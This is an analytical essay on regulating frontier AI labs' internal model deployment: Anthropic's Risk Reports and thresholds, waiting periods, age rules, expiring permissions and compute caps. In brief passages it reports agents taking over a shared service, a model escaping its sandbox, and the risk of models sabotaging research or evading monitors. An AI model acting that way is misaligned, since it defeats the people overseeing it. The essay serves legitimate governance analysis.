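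Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe.

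Anthropic replaced the old intervals with Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risk than those in earlier reports. They automatically cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication.

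Under these limits, a model that enters internal use the day after one report's cut-off may not appear until the next report, almost seven months later. But Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model. In a case like Mythos Preview, the rule would have required an analysis 12 days before the announcement if the company had recognised the greater risk on the first day of internal use. If it had taken three weeks to decide, the analysis would have been due nine days after the announcement. A model that becomes slightly riskier each week might never prompt a decision, which is the problem in Kwon and Casper's example.

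Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how the system works in practice. It was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Under a law that applied only on release, the public would have learned nothing about Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal use begins and a long account of how the company monitors that use.

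### A threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

For the second, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

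Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as used to take two. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

Unlike a training-compute threshold, this threshold can be crossed through changes in how a company uses the models it already has. If better tools and more agents double the pace of research, the company can cross it without starting a large training run. To know whether it has, the company must measure the pace of research and decide what that pace would have been without AI.

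Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the February version was unclear. In July it changed the definition again to address a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case wouldn't cross the threshold, since the same trend might continue. Google DeepMind's steady trend in October 2026 could be such a case.

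The July change makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold less suitable for detecting dependence on AI. If ideas were getting harder to find and agents were doing more and more of the research to compensate, the company could hand most of its work to them without crossing the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic has already crossed it

After reading the private version of the August report, METR thought it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in that version that its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

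By November, Anthropic was less reassuring. Cotra quotes the filing for its planned share sale as saying the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In Cotra's personal view, METR's assessment and the policy's wording together suggest that Anthropic had already met it.

The public evidence, which leaves out everything Anthropic redacted, can't settle the matter. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and the true figure could easily be above or below two. The baseline is also uncertain, because the policy compares the new pace with the fastest earlier one, while METR's figure uses an average over about nineteen months. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before AI contributed much, the true ratio is lower. On the other hand, the policy only requires Anthropic to "expect" doubled progress, so a company forecast of doubling would be enough.

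Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop if it crosses the threshold. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, carry out ambitious security projects, and systematically test its models' alignment. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That condition may never be met, because several companies are close to one another in AI development.

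Anthropic partly accepts METR's earlier point that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of the work involved, and its July policy notes that adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure might be sensible. Such a threshold would be more useful than the current one if it triggered action while Anthropic still had time to improve its safeguards. By the time a company has good evidence that its rate of progress has doubled, it may have been moving at the new pace for most of a year.

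### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers important agents used only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also calls for reassessing an existing model when the conditions of its use change so much that earlier reports no longer apply. This rule could cover wider permissions or a much better scaffold, but it has the same weakness as the EU Code, because OpenAI decides whether the change is significant.

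In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions of its Frontier Safety Framework replaced those numbers with a commitment to test regularly. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added a review before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Delaney and colleagues quote its passage on internal deployments that carry a significant risk "of the model undermining human control".

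All three companies have a threshold for faster research, but they chose very different speeds.

| Framework | Pace of progress that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice as fast | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace, without much AI help |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (its highest level) | Five times as fast, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |

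A company whose progress had tripled would be well past Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's highest one. OpenAI's lower level applies when a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI can recognise that level earlier because it doesn't depend on measuring the pace of progress, but it has to decide what such an engineer would have contributed. Google DeepMind's wording is the most flexible of the three and the hardest for an outsider to check.

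OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules therefore require them to reassess a model after a big enough change, but not simply because they have used it for six months or given it ten million tasks.

### Proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's quarterly summaries would continue.

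The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, but this would do little about what the model does during the months of internal use before release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest on internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see changes to a model's permissions and workload without waiting for a summary. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times longer by then.

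An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't cover a model used only internally. Officials also can't request information about a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the rules with an internal model for years before anyone found out, unless an employee reported it.

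### What reporting standards would add

Two groups have tried to specify what companies should report while using a model internally. Delaney and colleagues' proposed standard for California, New York and the EU asks a company to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that using the model is acceptably safe. It should cover whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. If any of the three increases enough to undermine the argument, the company should send regulators an update within 14 days.

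This would make companies state which facts their conclusion depends on. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe because it can't complete long cyberattacks. A better scaffold or a bigger token budget could invalidate that argument, and the company would know which test to repeat. Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, arguments about what a model can't do will fail first. Arguments based on monitoring and limited access may last longer, but only if the company keeps testing those controls.

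Delaney and colleagues don't want a new report every time an engineer adds a tool or edits a prompt. They use the quarterly report to catch small changes that add up. They also suggest measures that would show how internal use is growing:

- the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete
- the computing spent on experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with those that people did
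- spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries

A regulator who received these figures each quarter could see a company's reliance on AI rising even if the company described the risk as unchanged in every report. The figures would be harder to compare across companies, because the same share of completed tasks could mean different things in different codebases.

The standard could fail to cover a public model that a company uses in riskier ways internally. The company first checks whether a system poses more risk than any AI system it has released. The standard's examples are models that are more capable, have fewer safeguards or were trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A public model that runs internally with the usual safeguards, but in thousands of copies and with access to the company's training systems, doesn't clearly fit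 any of these examples. Delaney and colleagues count expanded access as a reason for concern elsewhere, but a company that took the list literally could decide at this first step that the standard doesn't cover the model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) avoids this by defining internal models by the work they do. A model counts if the company uses it for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Under this definition, a company would still have to report on its internal use of a model after releasing it.

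They would have companies disclose how long agents usually work without a person steering them, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also report what share of their internal inference goes to these models and roughly how many employees have access. Most current rules don't specifically require any of these figures, and all of them can change while a model's weights stay the same.

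Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit would require reports even from a company that never calls an update major. It would work only as long as the benchmarks can still detect improvement, and the best models may soon reach the maximum scores on the two recommended benchmarks.

Companies have some good reasons to keep this information private. A sudden rise in the computing used for internal research could alert competitors to a breakthrough and encourage them to speed up. Details of the monitoring could help a dishonest employee or a misaligned model avoid it. Both groups would therefore send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted reviewers and publish only summaries. Somebody with access still has to check the information against the company's records, and neither SB 53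 nor RAISE provides for such a check.

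## Triggers based on time

Most existing rules let the company decide whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment. A fixed deadline, such as sixty days after training, removes that discretion because it applies regardless of how risky the company thinks the model is.

Proposals include three kinds of time-based trigger. A waiting period stops a company from using a new model, at least for AI research, until a set time after training. An age rule allows AI research only with models that finished training some months ago. An expiring permission lets the company start using the model but expires on a set date unless someone renews it. Waiting periods got most of the attention in late 2026, although only an expiring permission limits how long a company can keep using a model.

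### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

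Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, Anthropic has for years used its models to make calculations on its chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human understanding the process. To draw a line between them, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company shouldn't be allowed to use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could later make the period much longer.

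Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still use the model for safety research, security work or customer products from the first day. The restriction doesn't apply to a model that only matches the best existing one, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

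In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each wait.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay at the same time, but accounts differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a model's release, while *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay to pre-training the next model, from November to January. Lifland also treats it as a pre-training delay. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model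 while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction depended on the state of the safeguards, so its length was not fixed in advance.

### Filing a fingerprint of the weights

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) worked out how such a rule might operate, nearly three weeks before Amodei's second essay. Wang's version is stricter than Amodei's in one way, because it blocks all internal use except safety testing.

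During training, a developer regularly saves the model's weights as checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, the developer would compute a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use and file the hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The auditor can later confirm that a model is exactly the one whose hash the developer filed, without holding the weights.

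The period starts when the company files the hash. Wang would begin with a minimum of 10 calendar days and possibly increase it to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These problems include faults that appear only when many agents work together, a job runs for a long time or a model keeps memories.

The company may keep training the checkpoint's weights during the wait. Wang considered blocking this too but decided against it, because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one delayed training, and because better methods would accumulate during the delay and produce a sudden jump when training resumed.

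The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It exempts models below a minimum level of capability, to avoid covering harmless ones. If a developer claims that a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, the developer faces a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify.

The company must compare each new model with the last model that completed its waiting period, rather than with the version just before it, so this comparison also catches small changes that add up.

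In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to deal with one specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage, and the company might have just trained a corrected version that could stop it. A standards body or legislature would then have a fixed time to confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

A company would still have a model to use under the rule. If it files a checkpoint every Monday and the wait is 10 days, each one becomes available on the Thursday of the following week. After the first wait, staff always have a model between 10 and 17 days old.

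Hashes also don't reflect some changes that matter for long internal use. If engineers fine-tune the model, the hash changes and the new version needs its own wait. But the hash stays the same, so no new wait starts, when they give the model a much better scaffold, a token budget 20 times larger, or access to the company's training systems.

### Keeping research nine months behind

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a much longer interval in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group had spent less than a week on its proposals and called them tentative.

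A waiting period that applied to every model would have the same form as an age rule, since a model that must wait 60 days is at least 60 days old when research with it begins. The two differ mostly in purpose. A 60-day wait gives a company time to test, while a nine-month age rule keeps the AI doing the research well behind the AI the company can build, which should slow progress. Lifland and colleagues also want to delay the point at which a model doing research could sabotage that research or train its successor to serve the model's own goals.

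METR's latest trend gives a rough idea of how far behind each rule would keep a company's research. If a company's newest model had a 27-hour time horizon and its earlier models had followed METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest one it could use for research would have these horizons:

| Minimum age | Time horizon of the newest permitted model |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 25 hours |
| 60 days | 18 hours |
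| 90 days | 15 hours |
| 9 months | 5 hours |

Under an age rule, staff will have found many of a model's common faults before the company can use it for research, a safety advantage that these figures don't show. By then, the company may have nine months of experience with the model in customer service, ordinary software work and other places where a mistake does less harm than it would in training the next model.

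But engineers will also have had nine months to improve the model's scaffold, the tools built around it. A better scaffold alone roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on one set of software problems. A company under an age rule has a strong incentive to improve its scaffolds, because it can't get the same gains by switching to a newer model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) mentions a version of the rule based on ability, under which a company could use any AI no more capable than the ones it had trained nine months before. That version might also limit gains from scaffolds, if the company had to test the whole system and not just the model. But it would bring back the measurement problems that a rule based on dates was supposed to avoid.

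### Patel's amendment and the internal-public gap

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) likes Amodei's idea but would add the condition that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

Starting a waiting period at release instead of at the end of training would usually mean a longer wait. With a three-month period, a company that needs four months after training to prepare a model for the public could use it for AI research seven months after training ends. The company could shorten that wait by releasing the model sooner, but it could not shorten a period that starts when training ends.

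Patel mainly argues that building the next AI is the most dangerous use a company could make of a model. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to notice a group of agents planting faults in the data for the next model. A model should therefore be at least safe enough for the public before it is used for this work. Companies could still take time to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for that while its developer waited.

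That last concession weakens the test somewhat. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once it had released Fable, the public model. The public would then test a model with extra safeguards, mostly in conversations and ordinary work, while the company ran a less restricted version with access to its own systems. Three months of public use would reveal many faults, but probably not the ones that appear only when hundreds of agents run training jobs together.

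Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nothing is done. Preparing a model for release takes safety filters, legal work, agreements with cloud providers and training in skills that don't help AI research, such as making slides. Releasing a model that replaces more workers may also provoke the public and the government. Income from today's models matters less to a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence. When progress speeds up, the same delay in months also means a larger gap in ability.

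*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) uses scores read from a chart in METR's study of Anthropic to compare the company's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. If the index rose by 20 points a year, 5 points would be three months of progress, but the index's units are arbitrary and the figures cover only one company over seven months. They show that a gap existed, but not whether it is growing.

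*Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally, argues that well-meant safety rules can widen this gap. If a rule delays only the public release, the company keeps using the model to build a better one, and outsiders see less and less of what is happening. By the time the dangerous model is up for release, an earlier internal model may already have shaped its goals. The essay suggests releasing models before companies use them for internal AI research, at least once the models can nearly automate that research. It also gives the best argument against this: competitors can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its answers.

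### Why 60 days of waiting buys about four months

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The forecasting model simulates AI research as a feedback loop and predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces an earlier version. According to Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), the latest version assumes that computing grows by about 180% a year, regardless of the pace of progress. It also assumes that AI's judgement about research improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

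A waiting period has a limited effect in this loop because research continues with the best model the company may already use. The loss from one wait is easy to calculate in a simplified case:

days lost = wait × (1 − research pace with the old model ÷ research pace with the new one)

Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and three times as fast with the new one. A 60-day wait then sets the company's research back by 60 × (1 − 2/3), or 20 days. If the old model were just as useful as the new one, the wait wouldn't set it back at all. The company would lose the full 60 days only if all its research stopped.

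The losses build up because a late model delays the model it helps to build. Over several generations, the total delay can be longer than any single wait, as in Gould and Bostock's result. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasts to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones, assuming the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
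|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. They agree well with Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the same group's model, so the agreement isn't independent support. Bodkin's essay presents a variant in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising result will matter in the real world. That change alone delays the date at which AI outperforms top experts by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. Nobody knows which assumption is right, and the choice matters far more than whether companies wait 14 days or 90.

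By these estimates, the proposal falls short of Amodei's own aim. He argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would cause a delay of only 126 days, about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case.

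A wait also delays progress less now than it will later. If a new model raised AI's speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.6 times to 1.8, a 60-day wait would set progress back by a week. Lifland sees some value in practising while the setback is small, and estimates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, with research continuing, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

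### Day 61

A waiting period only limits when a company can start using a model. Once the wait ends, the company can run as many copies as it likes, with any tools, for as long as it wants.

Suppose two companies use the same model for a year at the same daily rate, but one first waits 60 days while the model is tested. Both give the model the same number of tasks, so they face the same chance of a rare catastrophic failure unless the tests find the fault that would cause it. The tests are unlikely to find a fault that appears once in ten million tasks.

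The waiting period is better at catching common faults, as long as testers use the model the way staff will later. But they can't test it with a scaffold that engineers don't build until the sixth month, so a company needs a recurring review date for changes like this.

### Permissions that expire

Companies can already grant temporary permissions on a small scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey for AI companies, asks whether they restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. One possible answer is that staff must apply with a genuine research need and get access only for a limited time. That permission applies to a person, whereas an expiring permission for internal use would apply to the model.

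Such a permission might last 90 days and name the weights, the scaffold, the tools and the systems the model can reach. Before the permission expired, the company would retest the model in its current setup, compare the results with those from the last approval, and list every incident and change in access. If nobody renewed the permission, the company would have to stop using the model. By contrast, a company that only has to file quarterly summaries like those California requires can keep using the model whatever it reports.

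Regulators in other industries have a lot of experience with time-limited permissions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a new reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 more. The renewal review concentrates on ageing, and the owner has to show how it will manage parts that wear out or become brittle. A model's weights don't wear out, so a review should look at what has changed around them, because only repeating the original tests on the same weights would find little.

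A reactor's owner who applies to renew its licence at least five years before it expires can keep operating until the commission decides. An AI regulator would also have to choose whether permission continues while an application is pending, but on a much shorter timescale. If permission continued, a slow agency would make the expiry date meaningless, but if it lapsed, the delay could accidentally shut down a company's research. As a compromise, the regulator could let the company continue at its previous level of use, with no new tools or extra copies, until it got an answer.

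Medicines are a closer comparison, because regulators review them again to catch rare harms that wider use reveals. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a certain side effect, the trials rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, the first authorisation lasts five years, and regulators then reassess the benefits and risks using what doctors have reported since. After one renewal, the authorisation normally has no end date.

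AI companies could use a similar schedule, with a first permission of 30 days and longer ones after each clean renewal. But a company may change how its model works every week, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. Longer periods would therefore make sense only if a major change, such as giving the model access to payment systems, restarted the schedule at 30 days for that work.

Internal auditors could prepare a renewal, but if they also approved it, the company would be renewing its own permission. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the main options for how often auditors might examine a developer: yearly, half-yearly, quarterly, in response to events, or continuously.

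### Competitors that don't wait

A company that waits gives an advantage to any competitor that doesn't. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would set it back only about five days for each new model, at the research speeds used above. A law covering every American developer would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic competitors. But a rule that covers only models that advance the frontier would slow the leader more than the companies behind it.

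China is the harder case. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and a waiting period doesn't take those chips away. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. For example, China might pool its computing when American companies can't. If four American companies shared the US total equally,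 each would have only a little over twice as much as a pooled Chinese project.

Lifland and colleagues add that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. These arguments make a wait of 60 or 90 days look acceptable. They are weaker for a nine-month age rule, and weaker still for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are necessary and would probably require an agreement with China.

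### Ways around the clock

Companies could break a waiting period without anyone outside noticing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Such limits include a delay on internal use. A filed hash proves that a set of weights existed on a given day, but not that the weights went unused for the next 60 days.

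*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of work, the person who started it, the number of chip-hours and the model it used. Dean and Larsen designed the system mainly to check limits on research computing, but they explain how it could also check an age rule or waiting period. An auditor could look up which models each research job used and check them against the dates on which the company had filed those models.

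Dean and Larsen think the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for checking what share of its chips a company uses for research. But it could still let a company evade a waiting period, since 6% of 100,000 chips is 6,000, which is plenty to run a forbidden model on the few problems where it would help most.

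Companies could also evade these rules without hidden chips. Under Anthropic's wording, staff could describe a project as product engineering or safety research even if the results also improved the next model. Wang's rule leaves less room for this because it blocks all internal use except testing, but it lets the company continue training. The company could then use its unsolved research problems as reinforcement learning tasks and keep the solutions, and the auditor would see only a training run.

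Rules that companies can evade may still be useful, because a large evasion would have to involve many employees, some of whom might report it. But a company would gain the most from evading the waiting period when its new model is much better at research than the old one, which is also when the waiting period matters most.

### Choosing the number of days

Any particular number of days looks arbitrary, because a model doesn't become safe on its sixtieth day. Other industries accept arbitrary time limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has explained that the 40-year reactor licence was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not the limits of the technology. If nobody can agree on a perfect date, it may be better to choose one that everyone can check.

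There is some evidence about how much time testing needs. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Anthropic's 14 days are half that minimum (20 business days are four weeks). A 60-day wait leaves about a month to fix whatever the tests find and test again.

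The Hugging Face attack suggests that some problems take more than two weeks to appear. OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service about six weeks after first noticing the agents' message board. A 60-day test might have revealed the takeover if it had included many agents and a shared service, but not if it had tested one agent at a time.

A fixed number of days also becomes less useful as research speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a 60-day-old model is as far behind the newest one as a 120-day-old model used to be. The same period then slows research more, but gives testers no extra time to study a model that improves twice as much on the last one. Amodei's agency could lengthen the period, and Wang would raise the minimum in steps, but in both cases someone has to judge when to make the change.

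Days are also a poor measure of how much a company uses a model. A 90-day permission could cover nine million tasks at one company and a few thousand at another. US aviation rules deal with a similar difference by requiring inspections of small aircraft that carry paying passengers both every year and after every 100 hours of flying.

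## Triggers based on the amount and kind of use

AI companies have records of the jobs that run on their chips, though they have no meter for a model's use like the one that records an aircraft's flying hours. Several proposals would base rules on those records. The most detailed one would limit how much of its computing a company may use to make AI more capable. Others would regulate any company that spends enough on AI research, or set a maximum level of risk per month. A regulator could also require a new assessment whenever a model has done a certain amount of work or gained new permissions.

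### Logging every job

An auditor could use the log that Dean and Larsen propose to check a waiting period. The log is the first step in a system of verified compute disclosure. It links each research job to the AI agent that started it, and each agent to the jobs it launched, so an auditor who finds an unexplained training run can trace it to the agent that started it. For customers' work, the log records whether the results were later used to train a model.

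The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, training more capable models, and running agents to help with either. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities research:

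| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows both count as capabilities work, so its share falls from 66% to 20%.

Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. The company would pick them at random, weighted by how much computing each project uses. If a tenth of the computing classed this way really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure but nearly 100% over six months. Since the company writes the descriptions, the sample is useful only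 if an auditor also looks at the projects.

Lifland divides the auditors' work into checking that the chips they can see did what the company reported and looking for computing the company hasn't disclosed. The second task is harder because a company could rent chips elsewhere or use a competitor's public model for some of its research.

Dean and Larsen's error of about 6% is an untested estimate that assumes extra measures against cheating. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than it reports. To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen propose that companies first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with serious penalties.

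### The 15% cap

Supporters of "pacing" want to slow AI development without stopping it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what this would involve. Dean and Larsen, however, propose a specific limit: starting in January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its computing power for capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that this research compute cap would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable policy. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

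A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting the share of computing that the example company uses for research from 66% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its research computing. If its total computing then grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI reports for Anthropic's compute spending, its research computing will return to its old level after about 13 months.

How much the cut slows research in the meantime depends on how much work researchers can still do. Under the formula Tadepalli used, software progress would be about half as fast if human and AI researchers together got as much work done as before. But AI researchers run on the same chips. If AI did all the research and the number of agents fell in proportion to the computing, progress would be less than a quarter as fast. Tadepalli considers the importance of research computing an argument for rules that restrict it.

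The same calculation shows that a company under any percentage cap can still do more research by buying more chips for everything. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) suggests more flexible measures, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate or a tax with a variable rate, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance when the most dangerous period will come.

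Some research also needs few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that compute caps alone would slow such work much. However, the compute needed for the improvements that used significant resources doubled each year, so a cap may have more effect in future than it would have had in the past.

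Lifland wants a cap to cover research as well as large training runs. Otherwise, better methods would accumulate between runs, which could cause a sudden jump in capability at the next run or give China time to steal the methods.

Another question is where the freed computing should go. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

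These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, but they cast doubt on Dean and Larsen's example, in which 32 of the 46 percentage points taken from capabilities work go to customers and only 7 to non-capabilities research. If Gan is roughly right, the company should put more of the freed chips into safety research.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that a clear line is hard to draw. For example, after OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox, the company trained it to keep track of its instructions for longer. This was a safety measure, but it probably also made the model better at long tasks, so the training would use up some of the company's 15%.

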